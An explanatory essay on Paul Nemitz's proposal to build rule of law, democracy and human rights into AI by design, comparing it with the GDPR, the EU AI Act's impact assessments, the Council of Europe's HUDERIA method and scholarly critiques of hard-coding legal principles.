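# Paul Nemitz's proposal for rule of law, democracy and human rights by design in AI

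## What Nemitz proposed and the argument for it

Rule of law, democracy and human rights by design is a proposed duty on developers of artificial intelligence (AI). From the first stage of a program's development, they would have to consider how it could affect the basic principles of a liberal constitution, and build it so that it complies with them. The lawyer Paul Nemitz proposed the duty in 2018, while he was an adviser at the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU). He modelled it on a duty in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

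Nemitz had led the Commission's work on that regulation as a director. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, that his 30 years at the Commission also included work as a trial lawyer at the EU's Court of Justice, a leading part in the inquiry into mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, and a code of conduct on hate speech that the Commission agreed with the big internet companies. In 2018 he also sat on the German government's Data Ethics Commission. He has since retired from the European Commission and teaches AI law and data protection law at the College of Europe in Bruges.

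Nemitz (2018) set out the proposal in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece for a journal of the Royal Society, the British academy of sciences. He wrote it in a personal capacity. The piece is a lawyer's argument about what AI is becoming and who should set the rules for it, and it contains no experiment or draft statute.

Nemitz wanted to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In a shorter version published by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies in Brussels (FEPS, 2019), he called them the constitutional triad. Human rights protect the individual, above all against the state. Democracy here covers elections, parliaments and the public debate that informs them. The rule of law means that those in power act under general laws that people can know in advance and courts can enforce. Nemitz's argument depends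 heavily on the fact that the triad ranks above ordinary legislation in most liberal constitutions, so a court can set aside a statute that violates it.

### The model: data protection by design

Nemitz wanted to extend the duty in Article 25 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The article requires the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to adopt technical and organisational measures that put the regulation's principles into effect. It gives pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and keeping the key separate) as an example of a measure, and data minimisation (using no more data than the purpose needs) as an example of a principle. The duty applies both when the controller chooses the means of processing and during the processing itself.

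A second paragraph requires the controller, by default, to process only the data needed for each purpose. This limits how much data the controller collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A social network, for instance, may not make a new user's profile public unless the user chooses to.

When choosing measures under the article, the controller also takes into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and context of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. A village sports club and a hospital therefore have quite different obligations under the same provision. These qualifiers do not make the duty optional. According to Digital Watch, in *EDPB adopts guidelines on data protection by design & default*, the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, considers effective protection the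 core of the obligation. Ro, in *focus areas when implementing data protection by design and by default*, finds that practice is still inconsistent nearly a decade after the regulation was adopted.

The model would need some adjustment to work for AI. Article 25 does not cover companies that only write software for others to use, whereas Nemitz wanted the duty to cover programmers and their employers. Its measures also serve principles that the GDPR spells out, and no statute has a comparable list of what a program must do to respect democracy. Nemitz also did not say which of Article 25's qualifiers would apply to AI. Cost would be a difficult one to keep, because a controller may reasonably choose a cheaper safeguard for low-risk data, but it is hard to imagine a legislator accepting that respect for free elections was too expensive.

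### AI as a kind of law

Nemitz makes his central argument at the end of the 2018 paper. He predicts that in many areas of life AI will make or prepare decisions that people used to make, following rules contained in the program. He argues that a program that both contains and carries out the rules people live by functions like a law, and concludes that "AI must always be treated like the law itself".

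Nemitz argues that if AI is to count as law, it must pass the same test as any other law. A law must respect fundamental rights. It must be compatible with democracy, which means in particular that it came about through a legitimate procedure. It must also satisfy the rule of law, so it must not contradict other law in force and must be clear enough and proportionate to its purpose.

Nemitz argues that AI will be acceptable only if its developers build in respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the outset. He compares this to architecture, where an architect considers the building code from the first sketch instead of waiting for an inspector to find problems. Programmers, he says, should likewise ask how their program could affect these three principles, and ideally should strengthen them.

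Suppose a city uses software to rank applicants for social housing. If the council had written the ranking criteria into an ordinance, a rejected applicant could ask a court whether they discriminate, whether the council had the power to adopt them and whether anyone can understand them. The applicant has the same interest in those questions when the criteria are written into a program. The comparison with law works well here because it stops an authority from escaping review by putting its rules in software instead of an ordinance.

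Nemitz wants AI to incorporate the rule of law, democracy and human rights by design. Courts, by contrast, usually examine laws after parliament has passed them, and a legislature can repair a law that fails. One could argue that software, too, can be examined and repaired after release. Nemitz would have to answer that repair may come too late, and he does warn that AI could do major and irreversible damage to society. Whether engineers can build such principles into a program is a separate question.

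He also suggested that the law pair this duty with a simpler rule, which developers could apply without a theory of democracy. An act by an AI system would be illegal whenever the same act by a human would be, leaving aside intent and negligence, which a machine cannot have.

### Why a statute and not a code of ethics

Companies could take on such a duty voluntarily, and in 2018 many people hoped they would. Nemitz cited a count of ten ethics codes for AI. He did not object to company ethics that go beyond the law, and he thought ethical work could help prepare for legislation. But he rejected ethics as a substitute for law, because nobody can enforce a code against a company that ignores it and the people who wrote it were not elected. He also suspected that companies were financing ethics initiatives to delay legislation.

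His constitutional ground for this position is the principle of essentiality, which requires parliament itself to settle by law any matter that is essential, either because it concerns fundamental rights or because it is important to the state. His examples are mostly disputes between parliaments and executives, such as the British case over whether the government could start the exit from the EU without a vote in Parliament. Nemitz extends the principle beyond such disputes to decisions that parliaments leave to companies. This seems fair, since a parliament that does not legislate leaves the matter to someone else in either case.

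Under the principle, lawmakers should check whether existing law already deals with a problem before passing a new statute. Nemitz thought it did for personal data, because the GDPR applies to AI as it does to any other processing. His example of a gap was political debate, where citizens need to know whether they are arguing with a person or a machine. No law then guaranteed that they would know, so parliament had to act.

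Nemitz answers the standard objection that law moves too slowly for technology by pointing to technology-neutral law, which states aims and duties without naming a technique. For example, in 2018 Facebook researchers published a tool that maps some 5,000 points on a moving human body. He expected it to make people identifiable from behind, by shape and gait. If so, body shape would become personal data under the GDPR without any change to the text. In *Democracy through law*, his 2021 epilogue for the *European Law Journal*, Nemitz argues that this works because people can read an old sentence in the light of a new situation, while code needs constant updates because computers cannot think.

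In *The Open Future and its Enemies* (2026), Nemitz, the journalist Matthias Pfeffer and the computer scientist Jürgen Pfeffer acknowledge that rules with open, technology-neutral wording give developers less legal certainty at the start, until courts fill in the detail. For a duty as broad as respect for democracy, that could take a long time.

Nemitz uses the history of the internet to argue that companies need binding rules. He begins with John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration that governments had no sovereignty in cyberspace, then turns to conflicts over copyright, transport law and tax. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook 110 million euros for misleading it about the takeover of WhatsApp. The most important case for AI is *Google Spain*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2014. Google argued that EU data protection law did not apply to its search engine and that the engine's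 automatic selection of results was not data processing. The court rejected both arguments. Nemitz concludes that a company cannot escape responsibility for a program by arguing that the program runs automatically.

This record supports his case against voluntary codes more strongly than it supports the claim that the internet was lawless. In *Google Spain* and in the WhatsApp affair, a law existed, a company tested it, and an authority or a court eventually applied it. These cases point to slow and patchy enforcement at least as much as to missing legislation.

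The other part of the case concerns power. Nemitz wrote about Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, and found four sources of power that he wanted people to see in combination:

- money, which buys political and social influence as well as promising start-ups;
- control over the infrastructure of public debate, on which candidates depend and which drains the press of revenue (by his figures, Google and Facebook took more than 80 per cent of new advertising money);
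- profiles of individuals, drawn from their behaviour online and offline;
- dominance in AI development, above all in the costly work of turning research into usable services.

The comparison with law depends on Nemitz's account of corporate power. Constitutions mainly bind the state, and a private company may normally do whatever the law does not forbid. Anyone who wants to hold a company's product to constitutional standards must therefore explain why that company differs from an ordinary business. Nemitz's explanation is that it has power of a kind that used to belong to states. However, the four sources of power he identifies describe five corporations, while his proposed duty falls on everyone who programs AI, including start-ups that have none of these sources. Pfeffer and colleagues fit the remedy to the problem more closely by calling for asymmetric regulation, with firm limits on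 monopolists and more room for small and medium-sized companies.

Ethics codes have since largely ceased to be an alternative to legislation. Pfeffer and colleagues count more than 80 of them, most now forgotten, and see no evidence that the codes changed how the biggest AI companies behave. In 2024, the EU passed its AI Act, a binding law on AI systems.

### Is a chatbot a rule?

The claim that AI works like law fits some systems much better than others. De Gregorio (2023), in *The Normative Power of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to find childcare fraud, which led to discrimination against certain "non-western" groups. A system that scores benefit claims is a rule in all but form, because it applies the same criteria to every claimant, officials act on the score, and a parent who needs the money cannot turn to another provider.

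As Nemitz words it, his test covers only AI that incorporates rules for society and applies them by making or preparing decisions, yet his conclusion addresses programmers of AI in general. Much of what people do with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT falls outside the test. They use it to draft a letter or explain a knitting pattern, and nobody has to do what it suggests. This gap between argument and conclusion hardly showed in 2018, but it is much wider now that most people encounter AI through assistants.

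De Gregorio offers the best reply on Nemitz's behalf. Lawyers have long said that code is law, meaning that software constrains people much as legal rules do. De Gregorio goes further and calls code a source of law because, he argues, a system that learns produces norms that nobody wrote down. A moderation system starts from a platform's published standards, but what it treats as hate speech shifts with the cases it handles. The norms behind a language model's answers also change with new information from developers and users. He calls this layer of norms the "rule of tech" and sets it beside the rule of law. On this view, a single answer from an assistant binds no one, but consistent patterns in its answers, such as which requests it refuses or how it describes a disputed election, work as a standard across millions of conversations. Pfeffer and colleagues adopt the idea and add that the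 power lies in the volume of decisions as well as in each one.

De Gregorio's argument supports part of the claim. A widely used assistant does have something like normative power, and that power is less visible than a newspaper's because users cannot easily see what the assistant tells other people. This is a good reason to make assistants open to scrutiny, but it does not show that they must pass every part of the test for a statute, because influence alone does not make something a law. Newspapers and dictionaries also set standards for millions of people, and liberal constitutions protect the press from having to show a democratic mandate. The case is stronger when somebody with authority acts on the output, as when a benefits office has an assistant summarise files and then bases its decision on the summary.

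His account also creates a difficulty for Nemitz. If a system learns its norms, its programmers did not write them, and care at the outset will catch only some of them. Developers remain answerable because they choose the data and the training goal, but they would have to keep watching the system after release. The comparison with an architect is little help here, because a staircase does not change its width after it is built.

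### Who adopts a program?

Nemitz's test for laws includes adoption through a legitimate procedure, but parliaments don't vote on chatbots. Taken literally, the requirement would mean that every commercial AI product fails or that legislatures must vote on each release, and he plainly wanted neither.

A more workable reading follows from the building code. The legislature adopts the code, and a house is legitimate because it complies, without a separate vote. De Gregorio makes a similar point about norms from outside the legal system: formally, they bind people in a territory only if the law tolerates, accepts or authorises them. On this reading, parliament must have authorised the benefits office's automated scoring. Under the principle of essentiality, it must also have settled the criteria that touch fundamental rights, which the office may not leave to a software supplier. For a private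 assistant, a democratic law need only set the limits within which the company is free to design. Pfeffer and colleagues also want citizens, experts and civil society groups to take part in AI projects. That may well improve a product, but it does not provide a democratic mandate, because the people whom a company invites represent nobody in the constitutional sense.

If the building-code reading is right, the legislator is responsible for ensuring that a rule has a democratic origin, and the programmer has nothing to build in for that purpose. Nemitz instead asks programmers to think about their program's effects on democracy, for example on elections or public debate. His test of where a rule comes from and his design duty concerning what a program does are both reasonable, but the duty does not follow from the test. The duty to protect democracy by design therefore needs its own justification,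 which the argument from corporate power supplies, at least for the largest companies.

### How the formula changed

The wording has changed since 2018. In 2021 Nemitz and the standards engineer Konstantinos Karachalios brought together a group of American and European experts, who published a manifesto on democracy and AI. In the manifesto, which Nemitz reprints in his epilogue, they called for the rule of law, democracy and fundamental rights, among other things, to be "protected by design throughout the life cycle" of a system. The phrase "throughout the life cycle" partly addresses the problem of systems that change after release, and it brings the formula closer to Article 25, which also covers the time of processing.

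In the 2026 book, "by design" has at least three meanings. "Legality by design", which the authors introduce just after citing De Gregorio, is a principle for developers about how a program behaves, and they contrast it with Silicon Valley's motto "move fast and break things". It is a narrower and more practical form of the 2018 idea, because a developer can look up what the law forbids. The authors also describe the AI Act as a first step that only averts danger, and they want the next step to be a legal duty on AI and platforms to respect fundamental rights, support democracy and comply with the law by design.

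Pfeffer and colleagues define "democracy by design" as clear legal rules on what AI may and may not do, which makes it a task for parliament rather than engineers. A ban on comprehensive personality profiles, which they demand elsewhere in the book, would count as such a rule, and engineers would only have to leave the profiles out. De Gregorio proposes a similar remedy, a legal limit on how much decision-making people hand over to machines.

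The book also calls for technology policy that structures the market to avoid concentration of power "by design". It calls for mandatory decentralisation and interoperability, meaning that rival systems can work together and customers can move between them. It cites the Fediverse, a network of separately run social media servers that exchange posts, as a design that makes centralisation difficult. Its example of the opposite is Nvidia, whose CUDA software works perfectly only with Nvidia's own chips, so customers who have built on it tend to buy the same chips again. Changing this takes competition authorities, public buyers and new legislation, because a programmer working on a single product could not do it.

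It is possible to meet one of these duties and fail another. An assistant that scrupulously follows the law could still belong to a company that controls the whole market, and discriminatory programs could be widespread even in a market with many small suppliers. In 2018 Nemitz's reason for placing a duty on software was the power of a few corporations. By 2026 that power had itself become something to design against, and much of the design work had passed from the programmer to the state.

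## The three levels of impact assessment

Before developers can build respect for democracy into a program, they have to find out how the program could damage democracy. Nemitz therefore combined the design duty with compulsory impact assessments at three levels. Parliaments would study a technology as a whole. Developers and users, by which he meant organisations that apply AI, would assess particular systems. The AI Act calls these two groups providers and deployers. Individuals would have a right to learn how a system works and how it affects their own interests.

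### Parliaments

In parliamentary technology assessment, experts advise a legislature on what a new technology can do and how it may change society. Nemitz wanted these assessments to establish whether a technology affects essential interests and what legislation it needs, ideally before anyone deploys a high-risk technology. Governments and legislators decide what to do with the findings.

Governments first assessed draft laws to estimate what they would cost businesses, and they now also look at the effects on society. A technology assessment differs because it starts earlier, when there may be no bill, and it can conclude that existing law is enough. Bills don't always get a proper assessment. For example, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a campaign group, complains in *AI Omnibus* that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act didn't get one.

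Nemitz traces the European practice of technology assessment to the philosopher Hans Jonas. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Jonas argued that technology had extended human power far beyond human foresight. He concluded that people have a duty to investigate the distant effects of their actions, and that when the stakes are very high, predictions of harm should count for more than predictions of benefit. Technology assessment gives the duty to investigate to an institution. Jonas's rule about predictions is harder to adopt, because a parliament that applied it to every technology would have trouble permitting anything new.

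Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, before Jonas's book appeared, and withdrew its funding in 1995, after the Republicans had won both houses. Nemitz mistakenly writes that the office closed under President Reagan, who left the White House in 1989. The error does not affect his point that the United States gave up such an institution while European parliaments kept theirs. The European offices share a database of their studies, which by 2018 included several on AI.

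Nemitz calls for obligatory assessments on all three levels, but he does not say who could oblige a parliament to carry one out. Early assessments can also miss a lot. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, for example, contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

### Developers and users

For the second level, Nemitz again started from the GDPR. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. He wanted a law to extend this duty to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whether or not a system processes personal data. The duty would apply at least to AI that could be used to exercise public power, in politics or in services of general use. Because potential use would be enough, a company could not avoid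 the assessment by saying it had never meant its product for politics.

Developers would have to finish the assessment before they released a program or marketed it to clients. The law would set the standards in general terms, public authorities would check compliance, and sanctions would have to be heavy enough to deter violations. The public would have access to the assessment for AI used to exercise public power or used widely by the public. In high-risk cases, a public authority that uses the system would also have to make its own assessment and present a plan to reduce the risks.

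This second assessment is useful because the organization using a program knows things about its effects that the maker doesn't. The maker of a fraud detection program may know how often it flags innocent people, but only the benefits office knows whether a flagged family gets a phone call or loses its benefits that week.

EU law now contains parts of this scheme. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use such a system. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these deployers are public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health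 insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI therefore does not have to carry out a FRIA, although recruitment counts as high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk duties apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, benefits and policing.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a framework convention on AI that comes closer to Nemitz's subject matter because it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU signed it in September 2024. Article 16 requires the states that join to adopt measures for assessing and mitigating risks to all three. The organisation's AI committee then adopted a non-binding method for doing so, called HUDERIA. An assessor first examines the context to decide whether a system needs closer study, then consults the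 people it may affect. The assessor then judges how grave, widespread, reversible and likely each harm is, and draws up a plan to mitigate the harms.

| | Nemitz (2018) | DPIA (Articles 35 and 36 GDPR) | FRIA (Article 27 AI Act) | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Developers and users; in high-risk cases also the public authority using the AI | The controller | Public bodies, private providers of public services, certain lenders and insurers | Public or private bodies that adopt the method |
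| Trigger | Potential use in public power, politics or services of general use | Likely high risk to people's rights from processing personal data | First use of high-risk AI listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure | National rules or a voluntary decision |
| Subject | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law, even without personal data | Need for the processing, its proportionality, risks to people and safeguards | Use of the system, people affected, risks of harm to them, human oversight and remedies | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
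| Publication | Yes, for public power or wide public use | No general duty | Summary in an EU database for public bodies, with exceptions for policing, migration, asylum and borders | No binding duty |
| Review | Public authorities check compliance | The controller must consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains | The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority | National arrangements |
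| Sanction | Deterrent sanctions | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | No specific EU fine in the 2024 text | None in the method itself |

In the 2024 text of the AI Act, Article 99 lists the duties whose breach can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The list includes the provider's duties and the deployer's general duties under Article 26, but not the duty to carry out a FRIA under Article 27. A missing FRIA therefore carries no fine set at EU level. Member states must set their own penalties for infringements of the Act, and they could include this one. A public body that skips the FRIA may also face a fine for breaching Article 26, because it must register its use of the system and the registration includes a summary of the FRIA, though each state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies.

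The FRIA also covers less of human rights, democracy and the rule of law than the AI Act's opening article might suggest. Article 1 includes democracy and the rule of law among the things the Act protects (marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), but Article 27 requires the deployer to describe harm to particular people or groups. A ministry could therefore complete the form without considering how its system affects public debate. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that EU law leaves public authorities free to conduct broader or deeper assessments than Article 27 requires. A city could therefore add HUDERIA's questions on democracy to its FRIA without waiting for the EU to require it.

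Some systems will not undergo a FRIA because their providers decide that they are not high-risk. The Act exempts a system in a high-risk area if, for instance, it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence decisions. FRA gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish where the person comes from. A provider might call this preparatory, but if the software misidentifies a dialect and nobody corrects the error, officials may conclude that the applicant is lying. Providers must register their reasons for deciding that a system is not high-risk, except in asylum, migration and policing.

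### The individual's right to an explanation

Nemitz's third level is a legal right for people affected by AI to know how a system works, what logic it follows to reach its results, and what those results mean for them. He believed that the GDPR already provided this right where AI processes personal data, so the new law would mainly cover AI that does not. He also rejected technology companies' claim that they cannot explain AI decisions. He argued that public authorities must give reasons for their decisions, so they may not use a program whose decisions nobody can explain.

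The Court of Justice of the EU has since clarified the right under the GDPR. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, the agency had to describe the procedure it actually applied clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not have been enough. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is probably the most useful information for a refused applicant. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

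Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that deployers base on high-risk AI listed in Annex III, again except in critical infrastructure. The right applies even when no personal data is involved or an official makes the final decision, so it fills part of the gap Nemitz identified. But the deployer only has to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person who asks. If the police use software to choose which streets to patrol, residents of a heavily patrolled street feel the effect every day, but nobody has made a decision about any one of them, so Article 86 probably does not help them. Nemitz's version would, because he tied the right to the effects of AI on a person's interests. Neither version guarantees that an explanation accurately describes what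 happens inside the model.

A right to an explanation is also useless to people who do not know that AI played a part. Two organisations that use AI to search for information on asylum seekers' countries of origin told FRA that applicants do not learn that AI was used. One added that an appeal can therefore address only whether officials overlooked relevant sources, not the use of AI. A school system that used AI to test children's reading told parents by letter that the analyses were "completely objective". Parents had no formal way to complain about the results.

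### How organisations assess AI in practice

FRA's interviews also show that practice was far from Nemitz's second level shortly after the EU adopted the AI Act. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They interviewed 11 providers, 10 deployers, 5 organisations that were both, and 12 outside experts. None of the 26 providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias.

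The interviewees overlooked some obvious rights. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. A deployer of an asylum tool called it an "unspoken premise" that the tool did not compromise the rights to asylum and a fair trial. One provider said too few customers cared about fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines.

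These interviews show what organisations do when no law requires them to look beyond data protection. We cannot judge from them whether FRIAs will work, because the sample is small and the FRIA duty did not yet apply. Organisations may still lack the skills to do FRIAs once the duty applies. FRA also cites a pilot of the Dutch government's own rights assessment for algorithms, in which some participating public bodies lacked the expertise to carry it out.

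Critics fear that impact assessments become paperwork, with a company filling in a template and then releasing the product it had already planned. FRA found a case like this in employment. A deployer examined its system for gender and age bias, which raised awareness but led to no new measures. The 2026 amendments could make it easier to treat assessments as routine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to supply a questionnaire, including an automated tool, that lets deployers meet the duty more simply. Deployers may also copy in or refer to relevant parts of their DPIA. This avoids pointless repetition, but it may also encourage organisations to stay with data protection, the subject they know best. Mantelero (2025), a legal scholar who works on such assessments, also wants a lean design, but one that combines expert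 evaluation with participation by the people affected.

Nemitz expected assessments to do more than check a product. They would inform the public about what AI can do, which companies otherwise keep to themselves, and make executives and engineers acknowledge the power they exercise. Informing the public depends on publication, and the law requires much less of it than he proposed. The GDPR contains no general duty to publish a DPIA, and the public sees at most a summary of a FRIA. Making engineers acknowledge their power requires them to take part, but the organisation that uses the system must carry out the FRIA. Engineers are more likely to encounter the provider's risk management under Article 9, and most providers of Annex III systems certify their own compliance.

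Still, assessment can change a product when someone with influence over it takes the findings seriously. One deployer of a reading test realised that the software might underrate children who speak another language at home. It asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let teachers register these pupils as second-language learners. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only when independent bodies with enough money and expertise oversee it. Nemitz's original scheme similarly called for control by public authorities.

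### A chatbot that gives voting advice

A general chatbot that voters ask for advice is a hard case for all of these assessments. In October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, online voting aids that match voters' views with party positions. The same two parties came out on top in more than 56 per cent of cases, and for one chatbot in more than 80 per cent (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The far-right PVV came first in about 30 per cent of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25 per cent (DutchNews.nl, *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025). Other parties hardly appeared, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

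The test measured the chatbots' advice, not how people voted. D66, a liberal party that the chatbots seldom recommended, narrowly won the election. But the problem does not seem to be limited to one country or election. Chatbots in Denmark also tended to favour certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

The right to an explanation would not have exposed this skew, which shows only when someone compares hundreds of answers. A voter who is advised to vote for the PVV may get a sensible explanation of that advice. Article 86 would not apply in any case, because nobody has made a decision about the voter.

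The FRIA would probably not reveal the problem either. Annex III covers AI intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, and the maker of a general assistant can say that it has no such intention. According to the Dutch trade journal Security Management, the Dutch authority wants AI that gives voting advice to meet the high-risk requirements. If that view prevailed, the provider would have to manage the risk under Article 9, but there would still be no FRIA. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is not a public body, a provider of public services, a lender or an insurer, and a voter at home does not count as a deployer. Even a voluntary FRIA might not reveal the harm, because it rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees the vote in European and municipal elections but has no corresponding article on national ones.

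Other duties come closer to what Nemitz wanted. A chatbot company may well have to carry out a DPIA because voters reveal their political opinions to it, but that assessment would naturally focus on how the company handles this data. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, which can include harm to society as a whole. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their effects on elections. This duty is the closest, but it applies to a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot itself or a service it is part of.

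Nemitz's second level applies most directly to this problem. A general chatbot is a service of general use with obvious potential in politics, so its developer would have to examine its effect on democracy before release. The company could run a test like the Dutch authority's, asking for advice on behalf of voters who agree with each party, then counting the recommendations and publishing the result. But a developer can't test a model before a spring release against party programmes that appear in autumn, and Nemitz set a deadline for the first assessment without requiring another before each election. The 2018 paper also suggests that lawmakers consider a duty from pharmaceutical law, under which manufacturers monitor a product's effects after it reaches the market. For a chatbot, that would mean repeating the test whenever an election approaches.

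The company would also need to know what result is acceptable. Recommending every party equally often would make no sense, because voters' views are not spread equally across the parties. The voting aids are a better basis for comparison, but a different choice of questions in them could favour other parties. A company should not decide this alone for millions of voters. Under Nemitz's scheme, parliament would decide, and it could set a standard for such tests, require chatbots to refer voters to recognised voting aids, or prohibit them from recommending a party at all.

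## Whether constitutional principles can be engineered

A parliament can set a standard for AI, but under Nemitz's design duty, programmers have to build legal principles into code, and his own account of law makes that look hard. In the 2018 paper, he defends the GDPR against the complaint that its wording is too imprecise for complex technology. He replies that legislators have to compromise, and that they write for people who can reason and for judges who settle disputes about meaning, not for machines to apply like code. If judges work out what a principle means case by case, a programmer cannot simply copy the meaning into a program beforehand.

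Suppose a benefits office uses a program that scores claims for possible fraud. The program flags high-scoring claims, and an official reviews each one and decides whether to stop the payment. What would the duty Nemitz proposes require of the people who write this program?

### The objection to hard-coding

While the GDPR was still a draft, Koops and Leenes (2014) asked in *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded* what its duty of privacy by design would mean for online businesses. They identified five complications with an extreme reading, in which the software itself enforces data protection law, and rejected it.

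For example, the GDPR allows the benefits office to use only the personal data it needs. A program can easily stop an official without the right password from opening a bank statement. It is harder for a program to decide whether the office needs that statement for a particular claim, because the answer depends on the other evidence and on how much intrusion a suspicion about 40 euros can justify. A programmer who must produce a yes or no has to settle this in advance, perhaps by allowing access to bank statements for every claim above 500 euros. No legislator adopted that rule, and it will stay in the program even if a court later interprets the law more strictly.

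Constitutional principles are vaguer than data protection rules, so the objection is more serious for Nemitz's proposal than for the GDPR. Even the GDPR's data protection by design requirement is unclear to specialists. Pohle (2019) recalls in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* that Ira Rubinstein sharply criticised the regulation for leaving open what Article 25 means and what steps a controller should take.

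Koops and Leenes concluded that the law should foster the right mindset in the people who develop and run systems. Nemitz, who calls for a new culture among engineers, would agree with that much. But nobody can enforce a mindset, and he objected to ethics codes for the same reason. He needs a duty that can be enforced but is less rigid than a rule written into code.

### A duty to keep decisions open to challenge

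In *Legal Protection by Design*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt describes such a duty and distinguishes it from "legal by design", in which engineers translate legal norms into software so that compliance becomes automatic. She considers "legal by design" a contradiction in terms, because legal norms need interpretation and people must be able to contest them. In her view, a rule that nobody can disobey is discipline or administration rather than law.

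Legal protection by design instead obliges builders to preserve people's ability to contest what a system does. They must build in procedural checks and make the system testable, because people can't effectively challenge an output that can't be tested. The program at the benefits office would have to record which data went into each score and let an outside expert rerun the score with different data, but its builders would not have to encode the meaning of "necessary". Hildebrandt also mentions training several types of algorithm on the same data. If two of them gave different results for a claimant, an official would have a good reason to read the file.

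Her account complicates Nemitz's preference for technology-neutral law. She argues that the law sometimes needs technology-specific rules to stay neutral, because a new technology can otherwise weaken an existing right in practice. A right to contest a decision is of little use if the program that prepared the decision kept no record, so a legislator may have to require such programs specifically to keep logs.

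Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) open *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* with a quotation from Nemitz's paper and try to turn his idea into a procedure. Developers of high-risk systems would consult the people affected, test the system before and after release, and keep evidence of their design decisions. An independent authority would check the results. The procedure is modelled on the "safety case" from offshore oil drilling, in which the operator must identify the hazards, explain its choice of controls and convince the regulator. The operator also has a general duty of care, so it cannot comply just by completing the paperwork.

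When rights conflict with each other or with a public interest, Yeung and colleagues use the method of the human rights courts. Most rights may be restricted only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate purpose and goes no further than necessary. The benefits office would therefore have to show that reading bank data catches fraud that less intrusive checks miss. If the harm to rights remained disproportionate, the developer would have to redesign the system or abandon it.

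This answers the hard-coding objection well, because it asks engineers to build a system that others can correct rather than get the law right once and for all. But critics of safety cases worry about confirmation bias, since a company that must argue that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. A blowout on an oil rig is also much easier to recognise than an affront to someone's dignity. Yeung and colleagues admit that the relevant branches of software engineering have no tradition of designing for human rights. Start-ups, for example, often use informal methods that leave a weak audit trail.

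### Logging, notice and human review

Some requirements of the rule of law are fairly easy to write as specifications. The program can store the data, the software version and the score for every claim. It can hold back any decision to stop a payment until the office has told the claimant about the flag and allowed two weeks for a reply. It can keep a case open until a named official has entered a decision. An engineer can test each of these functions before release.

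Human review is the least secure of the three, because a program can't ensure that an official thinks about a case before clicking the required button. The office can use the logs to detect careless review. If it knows from past investigations that half of all flags are wrong, its reviewers should be clearing about half of the flagged claimants, and one who confirms 98 per cent of flags is probably not examining the cases.

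### Equality requires a choice

A requirement to "treat groups equally" is incomplete, because a program can satisfy it in several incompatible ways. For example, a program might check two groups of 1,000 claimants for fraud, with 200 fraudulent claims in group A and 100 in group B. If it catches 60 per cent of the fraud in each group, and half of its flags are correct in each, it treats the groups equally by both of these measures. But it flags 120 of the 800 honest claimants in group A (15 per cent) and only 60 of the 900 in group B (6.7 per cent), so an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to come under suspicion.

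This follows from the arithmetic, and the programmer need not have made a mistake. When half of the flags are correct, every fraud the program catches comes with one honest person wrongly flagged. Group A has twice as much fraud, so it gets twice as many wrong flags, and it has fewer honest people to share them. In general:

false alarm rate = catch rate × (fraudulent claims ÷ honest claims) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags)

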